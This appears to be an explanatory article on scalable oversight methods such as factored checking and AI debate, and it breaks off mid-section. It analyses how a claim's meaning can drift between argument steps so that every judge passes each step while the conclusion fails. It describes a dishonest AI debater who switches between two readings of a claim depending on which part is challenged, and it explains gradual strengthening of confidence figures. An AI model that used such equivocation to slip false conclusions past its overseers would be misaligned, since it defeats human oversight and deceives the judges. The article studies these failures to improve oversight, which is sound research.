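# Catching equivocation between steps in decomposed and debate-based oversight

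## What is equivocation between steps, and why does oversight by parts meet it?

Equivocation is the use of one expression in two senses within an argument that needs a single sense. Philosophers have listed it among the fallacies since Aristotle, and the standard defence is to read the whole argument and watch for a word that changes its meaning. Under several methods for supervising AI systems, this defence is unavailable because nobody has the whole argument in view. In some, an overseer splits a long argument into small claims and has a different person or model check each one. In others, the overseer lets two AI systems pick out a single small claim and dispute it. If a word changes its meaning between parts, each part can look fine to whoever checks it, and the conclusion can still be false.

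### Why a judge splits an argument up

Researchers call the underlying problem scalable oversight. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) describe it as the question of whether an overseer with limited resources can evaluate and steer a more capable system, even without being able to reproduce its reasoning. The judge is the overseer who rules on a claim, and may be a person or a weaker model.

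*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a research project in quantitative social science. The project involves many small decisions that each have several plausible answers. It also has some unwritten requirements, such as not calculating hundreds of subgroup statistics and then reporting the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to judge the finished paper directly, but might still be able to tell whether a study it cites supports the point it is cited for.

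So the judge asks for a decomposition, which divides the claim into smaller supporting claims, called subclaims, and gives a rule for how they support it. The simplest rule is that the claim holds if every subclaim holds. Li and colleagues also allow looser rules. For example, a modelling assumption might count as justified if most of the correct published papers in the field support it, with each subclaim concerning one paper. A step is a single inference from some subclaims or pieces of evidence to the claim they support. If a subclaim is still too hard to judge, someone splits it again. With ten subclaims per claim, four rounds of splitting produce ten thousand small claims, so either many judges divide them or one judge looks at very few.

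The term "factored cognition" comes from the research organisation Ought, whose *Factored Cognition* describes the aim as solving hard problems through "small and mostly context-free contributions" from people who don't know the big picture. A person with fifteen minutes and a computer would probably fail to answer a question about a field of physics they had never heard of. But suppose they could hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, each with fifteen minutes and 100 copies of its own. It is an open question how much this arrangement could achieve, but no participant ever works on more than a fragment. The same arrangement can be used to check an argument, with each judge receiving one step that somebody else wrote. In a later tutorial, Ought presents this as a way to supervise the reasoning itself, whereas ordinary training supervises only the final result.

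Debate saves the judge most of the reading. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements until a human judge picks the winner. Their example is a choice of holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only one line of attack and reply, which the debaters follow until they reach a point the judge can settle. If both debaters are strong, that one path is evidence about the whole tree of possible arguments, just as a single game of Go between two professionals gives an amateur some evidence of which player is better. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues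 say experiments are needed to test whether that holds in a given setting. Results since then are uneven. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports gains for human judges and mixed results for weaker models acting as judges.

### Two ways for a claim to change

The textbook cases of equivocation fool nobody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Fallacies* has a familiar one, which takes "end" first as finish and then as purpose: since life ends in death, and its end is happiness, to be dead must be to be happy. A more realistic case appears in *The Use Of Ambiguous Expressions In Discussions* (1998), a conference paper on argumentation. Slightly reworded, it goes:

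1. Whatever the law prescribes is obligatory.
2. We should disapprove when someone leaves an obligatory act undone.
3. So we should disapprove when someone leaves undone what the law prescribes.

Line 1 is true if "obligatory" means that the law demands the act and may punish its omission. Line 2 is plausible if "obligatory" means that a person morally ought to do the act. Line 3 does not follow if the two lines use these different meanings. It does follow if both lines use the same meaning, but then we no longer have the same reason to accept one of them. For example, if "obligatory" has the legal meaning in both lines, line 2 would mean disapproving of every shopkeeper whose sign is a centimetre wider than the by-law permits.

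A claim can also change without any word having two senses. Strengthening is the use of an earlier claim in a form that says more than the argument established. Suppose a consultant's report to a firm contains this:

1. In the firm's records, staff who cycle to work took fewer sick days than staff who drive.
2. So cycling to work is associated with fewer sick days at this firm.
3. Cycling to work reduces sick days, and many of the drivers live close enough to cycle.
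4. So the firm would lose fewer days to sickness if it persuaded those drivers to cycle.

A judge who receives lines 1 and 2 should accept them. Another judge, who receives lines 3 and 4 with a note that an earlier part of the report establishes the effect of cycling, should accept those too. But between lines 2 and 3, "is associated with" became "reduces". The records are equally consistent with healthier people choosing to cycle. Line 2 therefore does not entail the first half of line 3, meaning that line 2 could be true while the first half of line 3 is false.

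Strengthening is related to the fallacy that Aristotle's Latin commentators named *secundum quid*, which consists of dropping a qualification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of spruce trees, which are green with respect to their foliage. It would be a mistake to conclude that they are green without qualification, because their trunks and branches are brown.

Drift is any change in a claim's content between the place where an argument establishes the claim and the place where it uses it. It covers both equivocation and strengthening. The border between the two is not sharp, since one could also call the slide from "legally required" to "morally required" a strengthening, but the difference matters to anyone trying to catch drift. In the cycling report, the wording changes from "is associated with" to "reduces", so somebody could notice the drift by comparing the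 words. In the argument about the law, the same word appears in both lines, so comparing the wording would not reveal the change.

### One claim with two readings

Beth Barnes, who ran debates between people at OpenAI in order to work out rules for debates between AI systems, described the general pattern in an interview with Daniel Filan. A dishonest debater wants the judge to accept some conclusion Y. The debater asserts a claim X, and asserts that X implies Y. The wording of X allows two readings:

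- X1, which is true but does not imply Y;
- X2, which implies Y but is false.

If the opponent challenges X, the debater says X meant X1 and defends that. If the opponent challenges the inference from X to Y, the debater says X meant X2 and defends that. The judge examines whichever part the opponent picks and finds nothing wrong with it. In the human debates, the expressions whose meaning shifted were as ordinary as "between" in a count of prime numbers and "the iceberg" in a puzzle about melting ice.

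In factored checking, equivocation can occur even without a debater who dodges. Suppose one judge receives X alone and reads it as X1, while another receives "if X, then Y" and reads X as X2. Both answer yes, and each is right under their own reading. Together they have established that some reading of X is true and that some reading of X implies Y, but the argument requires a single reading that is true and also implies Y.

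The same requirement protects an honest arguer from a hasty accusation. A word's having two dictionary senses doesn't by itself prove equivocation. In the argument about the law, as *The Use Of Ambiguous Expressions In Discussions* points out, the speaker may answer that "obligatory" meant obligatory in general, whether legally or morally. That single reading fits both lines, so the charge of equivocation no longer holds, but the speaker then has to defend line 2 on that reading, which will be hard.

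Barnes agreed with Filan that the pattern closely resembles the motte-and-bailey. The name comes from Shackel's *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005), a polemic against certain styles of philosophy. A motte-and-bailey castle had a stone tower on a mound, the motte, surrounded by enclosed land, the bailey. People wanted to live on the land, but it was hard to defend, so they withdrew to the tower when attacked. Shackel saw the same movement in thinkers who put forward an exciting doctrine, retreated to a dull and safe one when a critic pressed them, and returned to the first once the critic had gone. The simplest version needs only one ambiguous sentence, such as "morality is socially constructed". This is trivially true if it means people's beliefs about right and wrong, but radical if it means right and wrong themselves. The trivial reading corresponds to X1 and the radical reading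 to X2.

The comparison has limits. In a 2014 post for the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog, Shackel objected to readers who had begun to call the motte-and-bailey a fallacy or a form of equivocation. A doctrine is a body of propositions, and retreating from its bold part (the bailey) to its safe part (the motte) need not depend on the meaning of any word. The fallacy occurs when someone presents arguments for the motte as arguments for the bailey. This is a case of drift, which takes the form of strengthening in the cycling report.

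The post at the Oxford Uehiro Centre points out that when one person asserts the motte and another the bailey, a critic cannot fairly accuse either of a fallacy, because a fallacy requires a single argument. In oversight by parts, different copies of a model may well have written the different subclaims, but the decomposition joins them into one argument, so the charge does apply to the whole. However, no individual judge sees the whole argument. There is also no retreat for a critic to notice, because the two readings are in separate places from the start of a factored check, whereas Shackel's philosophers had to move back and forth between them in public.

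### Drift without a liar

Shackel was writing about intellectual dishonesty, and Barnes about a debater who means to mislead, but drift can happen without either. Aristotle's explanation of ambiguity, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes it, is that there are more things than names, so some names have to stand for several things. *The Use Of Ambiguous Expressions In Discussions* adds that people fail to notice ambiguity when the meanings are closely related. A listener can hardly confuse the two meanings of "bank", the side of a river and a financial institution, because they are unrelated. But the legal and moral senses of "obligatory" are close, and a general sense covers them both, so a listener can be misled. Presumably the speaker can be too. An author who shortens "is associated with fewer sick days" to "reduces sick days" two pages later may only have wanted a shorter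 sentence.

A monitor that looks for signs of deceptive intent would not flag the cycling report if its author was only careless. A judge also cannot rule against every debater who speaks ambiguously, because honest debaters have to use ordinary language, often in very little space, and will sometimes be ambiguous too.

Drift is also easy to confuse with simpler mistakes. Suppose the firm's records showed no difference between cyclists and drivers. Line 1 of the report would then be false, and a judge with access to the records could catch the error from that line alone. Or suppose the consultant had written, as one step, that the cyclists took fewer sick days and that cycling therefore reduces sick days. That would be a leap, a bad inference inside a single step, and the judge of that step would see both the premise and the conclusion. In the actual report, each judge is right about the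 text they were given. The fault lies between lines 2 and 3, in an inference that the report never states, so no judge checks it. If someone wrote that inference in, the drift would become a leap, and an ordinary check might well find it.

Long arguments can also be obfuscated, meaning they contain a flaw that neither debater can find in a reasonable time. Drift may be quite simple by comparison, since anyone who compares lines 2 and 3 will probably see it.

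### What a small check leaves out

A small check takes little effort because the judge reads so little. A judge of lines 3 and 4 does not need the firm's records, the method of counting sick days or the forty pages in between. But the text that the judge skips also settles what the words mean. The textbook chapter *Part Two*, on clarifying arguments, notes that a word with several possible meanings is not ambiguous if the context shows which one the writer intends. When Lincoln speaks of love in connection with liberty, the context rules out romantic love. Without that context, the reader would have to guess which meaning he intended.

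Readers tend to interpret ambiguous sentences charitably, which lets equivocation pass when each judge sees only one step. A judge asked whether acts that the law prescribes are obligatory will think of fines and courts, because the sentence is true on that reading. A judge asked whether we should disapprove of a person who neglects an obligation will think of broken promises, for the same reason. This is a sensible way to read an isolated sentence, but it leads the judges to accept both X1 and X2. Barnes told Filan that in the iceberg debate, a person who sees the phrase in one context easily settles on one reading and doesn't realise that it conflicts with another context they can't see.

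A judge could recover the meaning by reading the passage that establishes X, the passage that uses it, and any definitions they depend on. For one claim, that may take little reading. In a long argument, however, most claims rest on other claims whose words need to be checked the same way, and a judge who traces them all will end up reading the entire argument, which the judge could not manage in the first place.

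## Why can every step pass when the whole argument fails?

Logicians have long known that it is a mistake to combine answers from judges who read a claim differently. The mistake is easiest to see with a little notation.

### Some reading for each step, or one reading for all

Call any choice of one sense for each ambiguous expression in an argument a joint reading, r. Let OK(s, r) mean that step s is acceptable when its words have the senses that r gives them. A judge who sees a single step and accepts it has found at least one r that makes it acceptable. If every judge does so, then together they have established:

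(1) ∀s ∃r OK(s, r): for every step there is a joint reading that makes it acceptable.

The argument needs something stronger:

(2) ∃r ∀s OK(s, r): there is one joint reading that makes every step acceptable.

Statement (2) implies statement (1), because a single reading that works for all the steps works for each of them. The reverse doesn't hold, because in (1) the reading may change from step to step. Similarly, every person has a mother, but it doesn't follow that one woman is everyone's mother.

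Lewis's *Logic for Equivocators* (1982) gives a small example, the inference "A or B; not A; so B". Someone might accept "A or B" because it is true on one sense of A, and "not A" because it is true on another, even though B is false. In classical logic, true premises guarantee a true conclusion here only if A keeps one sense throughout, which Lewis called an unmixed disambiguation.

Reyle, in *On Reasoning with Ambiguities*, wrote the same contrast out in formulas. If the students get £10, they buy books; the students get £10; so they buy books. The students might get £10 each (a₁) or £10 between them (a₂). Write b for "they buy books". If a reader interprets the two premises separately, they amount to:

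((a₁ → b) ∨ (a₂ → b)) ∧ (a₁ ∨ a₂)

Now suppose the students share a single £10 and buy no books. Then a₂ is true, while a₁ and b are false. The conditional a₁ → b counts as true because its first half is false, so the whole formula is true and the conclusion is false. If the premises have to share a reading, they amount to this instead:

((a₁ → b) ∧ a₁) ∨ ((a₂ → b) ∧ a₂)

Here b follows whichever half is true. Reyle concluded that a reader has to interpret such sentences together rather than one at a time.

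### Two ambiguous words and three steps

Suppose a safety officer argues that an employee called Marta can put out a small fire:

1. Marta signed the register at every session of the fire course, so Marta completed the course.
2. Marta completed the course, so Marta is qualified as a fire warden.
3. Marta is qualified as a fire warden, so Marta can put out a small fire.

"Completed" could mean that Marta attended every session or that she passed the practical test at the end. "Qualified" could mean that the firm's rules allow her to serve as a warden or that she has a warden's skills, which include putting out small fires. Every judge has a copy of the rules, which allow anyone who attends every session to serve. The test is optional, covers all of a warden's skills, and is open only to people who attended every session.

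| "Completed" | "Qualified" | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| attended | has the skills | yes | no | yes |
| attended | may serve | yes | yes | no |
| passed the test | has the skills | no | yes | yes |
| passed the test | may serve | no | yes | no |

Statement (1) is true because every step's column has at least one "yes", but statement (2) is false because no row has three "yes" entries. The officer has not established that Marta has ever held an extinguisher.

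If the conclusion is instead "the firm may put Marta on the wardens' rota", step 3 holds when "qualified" means "may serve", and the second row has a "yes" in every column. This argument doesn't equivocate, though it uses the same two ambiguous words. A judge who rejected any step that fails on some reading would still reject it at step 1, because signing the register doesn't show that Marta passed a test. Reyle considered an even stricter rule, which requires the conclusion to follow under every combination of readings of the premise and conclusion. Under that rule an ambiguous sentence doesn't even follow from itself, because a sentence about pitchers could be about jugs as the premise and about baseball players as the conclusion.

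### More judges, or better ones

Putting more effort into checking each step makes the original argument about Marta more likely to pass. Each judge is answering the question "is there a reasonable reading on which this step holds?", and the correct answer is yes, so a more accurate judge is more likely to accept the step. Suppose each judge recognises an acceptable step 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The argument then passes all three judges with probability 0.9³, or about 73%. If the judges improve to 99%, it passes 97% of the time, and perfect judges always accept it. Taking a majority vote of three 90% judges on every step gives about 92%.

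The usual reason for having a panel is Condorcet's jury theorem. If judges are independent and each does better than chance, a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the panel grows. But this applies only to the question the judges answered, which here is whether each step holds, not whether the whole argument does.

Panels of language models may not deliver much of this benefit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither, a task close to judging a step. A panel is equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes, where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 votes, and adding more such judges could never raise that above about 2.6. On 51 of 1,000 items, all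 nine models disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators. Kohli didn't test whether models also tend to pick the same sense of an ambiguous word, but they probably do.

Extra judges could help if some of them took "completed" to mean "passed the test". They would vote against step 1, and the split vote might lead somebody to ask why. But a majority vote discards the split, and the honest argument about the rota would produce the same one. People also tend to interpret a word by what is next to it. *Developments in Sheaf-Theoretic Models of Natural Language Ambiguities* (2024) describes an experiment in which people interpreted short phrases made of two ambiguous words. In all the data, how often they chose a given sense of a word depended on which word it was paired with. Judges of step 3 all see "qualified" next to "can put out a small fire", so I expect most of them to favor the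 same sense.

### When every pair of steps agrees

Letting each judge see two steps at a time wouldn't expose the flaw in the argument about Marta either. Steps 1 and 2 both hold in the second row of the table, steps 2 and 3 in the third, and steps 1 and 3 in the first. Lewis once had beliefs with the same structure. He believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east-west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Any two of these beliefs could be true together, but not all three. Lewis explained that he used different beliefs on different occasions and never all of them at once. Similarly, when each judge sees only part of an argument, no judge considers all the steps together.

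Mathematicians study this as the difference between local and global consistency. In a constraint satisfaction problem, the task is to give every variable a value so that all the constraints hold. Here the ambiguous words are the variables, their senses are the values and the steps are the constraints. According to Atserias and Kolaitis (2023), in *Consistency of Relations over Monoids*, work on databases by Beeri, Fagin, Maier and Yannakakis established when local consistency is enough. Tables that are consistent in pairs always fit together into one large table if the pattern in which they share columns has no cycles, but they may not if it has one.

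In this theorem, two steps are consistent only if they leave open exactly the same senses of the words they share. Having some row in common isn't enough. Steps 1 and 2 are not consistent, because step 1 allows only the sense "attended" for "completed", while step 2 taken alone allows both senses. If the judge of step 1 tells the judge of step 2 that "completed" must mean "attended", step 2 holds only if "qualified" means "may serve". The judge of step 2 passes that on, and step 3 fails without anyone having to read the whole argument.

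This works because the three steps form a chain. It would fail for a triangle that Abramsky (2014) gives in *Contextual Semantics*. In a version of that triangle using words, a, b and c each have a broad and a narrow sense. One step uses a and b, another uses b and c, and a third uses a and c. Each step holds only if exactly one of its two words has the broad sense. Taken alone, each step allows both senses of both its words, so the notes rule nothing out. But if a is broad, b must be narrow, so c must be broad, and then the third step has two broad words. Starting with a narrow a fails in the same way. To find the contradiction, somebody has to pick a sense for one word and follow the consequences through all three steps. This can happen even when the reasoning isn't circular, because the cycle is in how the words recur.

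Twenty ambiguous words with two senses each have 1,048,576 joint readings. A computer can still search them efficiently if no step involves more than two of the words. Without that limit the problem is NP-complete, meaning it is roughly as hard as any puzzle whose solutions are quick to check. In practice, listing the senses is probably harder than searching the readings.

In *The Sheaf-Theoretic Structure Of Non-Locality and Contextuality*, Abramsky and Brandenburger (2011) found the same structure in quantum physics, using sheaf theory, a branch of mathematics about combining local pieces into a whole. Physicists can measure only certain quantities together, and in some experiments no single assignment of values to all the quantities fits the results of every joint measurement. In the strongest cases, such as the triangle, no overall assignment exists. In weaker cases, some local results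 fit into an overall assignment and others don't. Something similar to the weaker cases can happen in a good argument. A judge of step 2 in the rota argument might take "completed" to mean "passed the test" and accept the step, although the argument as a whole works only if it means "attended". So if two judges read a word differently, that alone doesn't show that anyone equivocated.

### Five points at a time

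Strengthening can also happen gradually. Suppose an engineer establishes that a spare pump is at least 60% likely to arrive before winter. The author of a report uses this claim six more times, raising the figure by five points each time until it reaches 90%, and then concludes that the town can do without a backup pump. The maximum risk of a late delivery has fallen from 40% to 10% without any new evidence.

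A reviewer who compares each version with the one before, and objects only to changes of more than ten points, never objects, even though the first and last versions differ by thirty points. If a reviewer tolerates changes of up to t points, n reuses can move a claim by n × t points without an objection. To keep the total under ten points over six reuses, the reviewer would have to object to changes of less than two points. This is possible when the versions give figures, but barely possible when they use phrases like "likely" and "quite likely".

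Comparing versions for similarity causes the problem, because each version can be close to the next while the last is far from the first. Entailment avoids this, because if each version entails the next, the first entails the last. A strict entailment check would reject the first increase, since "at least 60% likely" doesn't entail "at least 65% likely". A check that tolerates small changes can't guarantee that the first version entails the last.

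The same pattern appears in the paradox of the heap, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox*. One grain of wheat never seems to make the difference between a heap and no heap, yet a million grains make a heap and one doesn't. Halpern's *Intransitivity and Vagueness* argues that indistinguishability can hold across a whole chain of comparisons if it is modeled separately from a person's reports that two things are the same. That may solve the problem for the concept, but an overseer has only the reports. The pump case is easier than the heap in one respect, because an overseer can refer to the engineer's original figure instead of deciding where "likely" begins.

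Changes in certainty would tend to cancel if they went up and down equally often, but language models may raise certainty more often than they lower it. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the models tested were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise a text's certainty as to lower it when rewriting. One model had raised it in 20% of medical examples after one paraphrase and in 40% after five. These figures measure how often certainty changed, not by how much, so they don't show that it rises as steadily in real claims as in the pump example.

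### What context and definitions can repair

Fixing definitions helps when every judge receives them and has to use them. Suppose the officer must say what "completed" and "qualified" mean. Any choice leaves only one row of the table, and since every row contains a "no", the judge of that step can now see the fault.

Lewis imagined a pessimist who objects that nobody can disambiguate anything fully, because the words in the definitions are ambiguous too. Lewis granted that this might be so, but replied that logic only requires disambiguating until each statement is true on all its remaining readings or false on all of them. The officer needn't settle whether someone who left a session ten minutes early "attended" it, unless Marta left one that early. Lewis was unsure whether people can always disambiguate even that much on perplexing subjects.

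Restoring context helps if the judge learns which sense or strength the earlier step established. A note that "an earlier part shows that Marta is qualified" repeats the ambiguous word, so the judge of step 3 can still read it in a different sense. The judge needs to know why step 2 held, or which sense the officer intended. Preferably, the officer answers without knowing which step is under attack.

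Giving a judge more text does not always help it find errors. *NCV* (2025), which proposes a method for checking models' reasoning, reports that verifiers' attention is diluted when they are given a whole chain at once, and that splitting the chain makes errors easier to find. Which pieces a judge can compare matters more than how much text it sees. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (Chu, Damm and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,598 language models' answers to multi-step questions. In 145 of them, every step had support but the reasoning missed the question or failed to establish the answer given. In one, a model correctly worked out that the director of *Moonstruck* was born before the director of *Please Give*, then named *Please Give* as the film whose director was born first.

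Like equivocation, these failures lie between parts that pass inspection. Tools that compared the reasoning with the evidence caught at most 11% of them when set to wrongly flag no more than 5% of reliable answers. A judge that compared only the reasoning with the final answer caught 56.5% of the cases like *Moonstruck*, where the reasoning reached the right answer but the model gave another. A judge that compared the question with the reasoning caught 17.4% of the same cases. Neither judge was given the evidence.

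To catch strengthening, a reviewer may need only the original claim and its original degree of confidence. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) reports a similar experiment on systems in which one component passes its results to another. Every model tested was less overconfident when the result came with a signal of the earlier component's uncertainty. In the report about the pump, a reviewer who had the engineer's sentence beside the last use of the claim would see 60% next to 90%. Somebody still has to know which earlier sentence to fetch, and comparing every claim with every other soon takes a lot of work.

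## What happened when each judge saw only one step?

In January 2020, Ought published *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, which describes an experiment where people judged short arguments without seeing any of them whole. No AI system took part. Some of the arguments defended false claims, so the experiment could measure how often a false conclusion is accepted when each judge sees only one step.

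### Trees of claims about film reviews

An expert read a randomly chosen review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a "root claim" about it, such as that a film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% confident that the claim was true, or equally confident that it was false. Even if the claim was false, the expert then built a tree of support for it, in which subclaims supported the root claim and quotations from the review supported each subclaim. A second expert, who had also read the review, added rebuttals to each step using only quotations. The second expert could therefore show a judge another passage but couldn't explain what was wrong with the step.

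The judges didn't see the review. Some saw the root claim with its subclaims and rebuttals, and estimated how likely the root claim was to be true if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotations and rebuttals, and estimated how likely it was to be true. At least four people judged each step.

Ought combined the judges' estimates for each step by taking a chosen percentile and comparing it with a threshold. For example, the 25th percentile of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% is 17.5%, so a threshold of 50% would reject that step. One rejected step was enough to reject the whole tree. This "weakest-link" rule is more lenient than it sounds. A tree with four steps passes a threshold of 50% if each step scores 60%, but if the steps were independent, all four would hold only about 13% of the time.

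The experts built 51 trees, and Ought analysed the 49 that had enough judgments for every step. Of these, 24 had true root claims and 25 had false ones. The 2,722 judgments covered three versions of each tree: the root claim alone (depth 0), the root claim with quotations (depth 1), and the full tree with subclaims (depth 2). The full trees were very short arguments of about four steps each.

### How well the judges did

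Judges who saw only the root claim guessed correctly for 20 of the 51 trees, so they evidently couldn't rely on what they already believed about the films.

Precision is the share of accepted claims that are true, and recall is the share of true claims that get accepted. Ought cared most about precision, as would any overseer who mainly fears accepting a false claim. But a judge can be very precise by accepting almost nothing, so precision means little without recall. With the settings Ought picked for depth 0, the method accepted two claims, both true, for a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.08.

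With the full trees, the method accepted 11 claims, 10 of them true, for a precision of 0.91. Those 10 were out of 24 true claims, for a recall of 0.42. It also rejected 24 of the 25 false claims, so its accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were right, was 0.69. At depth 1, precision was 0.82, recall was 0.36 and accuracy was 0.65. The method accepted one more true claim and one fewer false claim with the full trees than at depth 1, and Ought concluded that the results didn't show whether the two depths really differed.

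All these figures depend on settings that Ought chose after seeing the data, to maximise recall while keeping precision above 0.80. For the full trees, the best choice was the 1st percentile with a threshold of 23%, which effectively lets the most sceptical judge of each step decide. Precision fell to 0.60 both with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50% (recall 0.50) and with the median and a threshold of 75% (recall 0.25). Since about half of the root claims were true, a precision of 0.60 means that passing every check made a claim only slightly more likely to be true.

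The results were this sensitive because judges of the same step disagreed widely. Judges also leaned towards acceptance, with average estimates above 50% for most steps, even when the expert considered the claim false. They may have read isolated sentences charitably, or they may just tend to believe a claim that comes with evidence.

Ought listed several other weaknesses. Its employees wrote both the claims and the trees, and were told to pick claims that suited trees of this size. Some people judged more than one step of the same tree, although Ought tried to avoid this and excluded judgments from people who said it had influenced them. Judges of root claims in the full trees could also see somewhat more text than judges at depth 1. *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) announced the results on a forum, where Wei Dai later commented that they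 did not seem very conclusive and asked what had happened to the planned follow-up.

### Nine false claims that passed

To study the mistakes, Ought used the 25th percentile and the 50% threshold, and listed nine trees with false root claims that had passed. (The precision and accuracy it reports for this setting imply eight.) It gave each tree one or more reasons:

| Tree | Judges overlooked missing evidence | Step too complex | Ambiguous or figurative evidence | Root claim perhaps not false | Poor rebuttals |
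|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | yes | | | | |
| 28, 31, 32, 33 | yes | yes | | | |
| 27 | yes | yes | | yes | |
| 30 | yes | yes | yes | yes | |
| 29 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 34 | | yes | yes | | yes |

Ambiguity contributed to three of the nine cases. In one, slightly simplified by Ought, the claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations were "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, and the review mentions that one of them is a college graduate. A judge who sees only the quotations will probably think of teenagers.

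Ought described this pattern with conditional probabilities. Let S be the false claim, q the quotation and t the full review. Then P(S | q) is above 0.6, but P(S | q, t) is below 0.1, because the rest of the review cancels the impression the quotation gives. The rebutter had about 200 characters to cancel it, while the relevant context could be spread over a 5,000-character review.

This resembles drift, because the review calls the activists "kids" in one sense and the argument needs the other. However, the meaning changed between the review and the first step of the argument, rather than between two steps. It also took only one judge choosing the wrong sense, rather than two judges reading the word differently.

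Another claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached audiences around the world even though China had banned the film. The subclaims established that the reviewer emphasised the film's political statements and its criticism of Chinese Communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. These support the similar claim that the reviewer was glad the film was spreading. But the reviewer wanted people to see the film for its artistic treatment of history, and none of the subclaims established that the reviewer was glad because of the politics.

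Going from "the film" to "the film's political statement" is the kind of change that strengthening involves. But it isn't drift, because it happened within one step. The judges of the root claim saw both the subclaims and the root claim, and still missed the difference. So even when a hidden inference is written out, which would turn drift into an ordinary leap, a judge may still miss the leap. A judge may also need someone to point to the words that changed. The rebutter couldn't do that here, because no quotation from the review states that a subclaim falls short of a root claim.

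The other trees are harder to classify. Eight of the nine involved missing evidence that judges overlooked, which could mean either an unsupported inference or a subtle change in a claim, and Ought didn't code the trees for equivocation. Of the three trees with ambiguous evidence, two had root claims that may not have been false. Tree 34 is the only one in which ambiguous wording helped a clearly false claim pass, and there the step was also complex and the rebuttals were poor. These results therefore can't support an estimate of the rate of drift.

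Missing context also made judges reject true claims. At the same setting, the method rejected 12 of the 24 true claims, and in six of these cases the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. One review showed approval of a film through a paragraph about the small cruelties its heroine endures, and no single sentence revealed much about the film's quality.

### One judge assumes what another tests

The experiment's instructions also allowed equivocation between steps, because one judge assumed a subclaim that another judge tested, and nobody checked that both judges read it the same way.

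Suppose the root claim is that a reviewer wouldn't recommend a film for young children, and one subclaim is that the reviewer calls the film dark. In the supporting quotation, the reviewer complains that half the scenes are so dark that the actors' faces disappear. The judge who checks the quotation takes "dark" to mean dimly lit and accepts the subclaim. The judge who checks the root claim takes it to mean grim, and accepts that a reviewer who finds a film grim probably wouldn't recommend it for young children. Both judges' estimates could be above 90%, and the tree would then pass even at the strictest setting Ought tried.

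The 49 full trees contained 158 subclaims that one group of judges assumed and another group tested. Deeper trees have more of these subclaims, since every subclaim below the root is assumed in one step and tested in another. Ought hoped to show that deeper trees would do better, and they may well when individual steps are too complex. But each added layer also creates more places where a word's meaning can change.

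Ought also proposed that rebuttals be claims with their own evidence. In the example, the rebutter could then write that the reviewer was talking about the lighting. This would probably help, but it relies on the rebutter having read the whole review. That is easy for a one-page film review and much harder for an argument that no one can read in full.

Each judge wrote a short explanation along with their percentage estimate, which gives some evidence of how they read the claims. Ought published these explanations with the rest of the data. The rule for combining judgments used only the percentages, so a judge's explanation that "dark" meant dimly lit couldn't affect the verdict. But someone could go through the explanations and count how often two groups of judges understood a subclaim differently.

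### Language models that answer in pieces

Later experiments gave the pieces to language models, mostly to answer questions rather than to judge arguments. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, by Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, mainly at Anthropic, described an early one in 2023. One of their questions was whether the cartoon dog Scooby Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. In a method called factored decomposition, a model split this into subquestions about what kind of animal Scooby Doo is, how big a Great Dane is and how big a pouch is. It answered each subquestion in a separate context, without seeing the original question. It then received all the subquestions and answers and gave a final answer.

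On 1,200 questions from four sets, ordinary step-by-step reasoning in a single context, known as chain of thought, was right 86.0% of the time. Accuracy was 85.6% when a model wrote subquestions and answered them in one context, and 81.8% with factored decomposition, which answers each subquestion in a separate context. So most of the loss came with the separate contexts rather than the subquestions. The model sometimes wrote subquestions that nobody could answer without the original question, and sometimes repeated them without fixing them.

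The separate contexts improved faithfulness, which is how well the stated reasoning reflects the way the model reached its answer. When the user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 21.3 percentage points with chain of thought and 9.2 points with factored decomposition, since the model couldn't see the suggestion while answering the subquestions. When the researchers put a mistake into the reasoning, the final answer changed 33.6% of the time with factored decomposition and 9.6% with chain of thought. An overseer who reads the reasoning would want this, because reasoning that has no effect on the answer isn't worth checking. But relying more on the subanswers also makes the final answer more sensitive to what their words mean.

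Separate contexts can also improve accuracy. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) combined several tasks in one prompt, using only tasks that models had solved in three out of three separate attempts. Accuracy dropped on every dataset except two whose tasks need little reasoning. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) gave each agent a single step, with error correction at every step and a filter that discarded suspicious outputs. This shows that a very long chain of tiny steps can be reliable when the work divides into well-defined actions, but not that the same would work for an argument in ordinary language, where a step can be correct in one sense and wrong in another.

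### Errors at the point of recombination

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, separated the losses that occur when models split a long text, work on the parts and combine the results. They defined the fidelity of the whole system, ρ, as its score divided by the ideal score, and wrote it as a product:

ρ(system) = ρ(task) × ρ(aggregator) × ρ(model)

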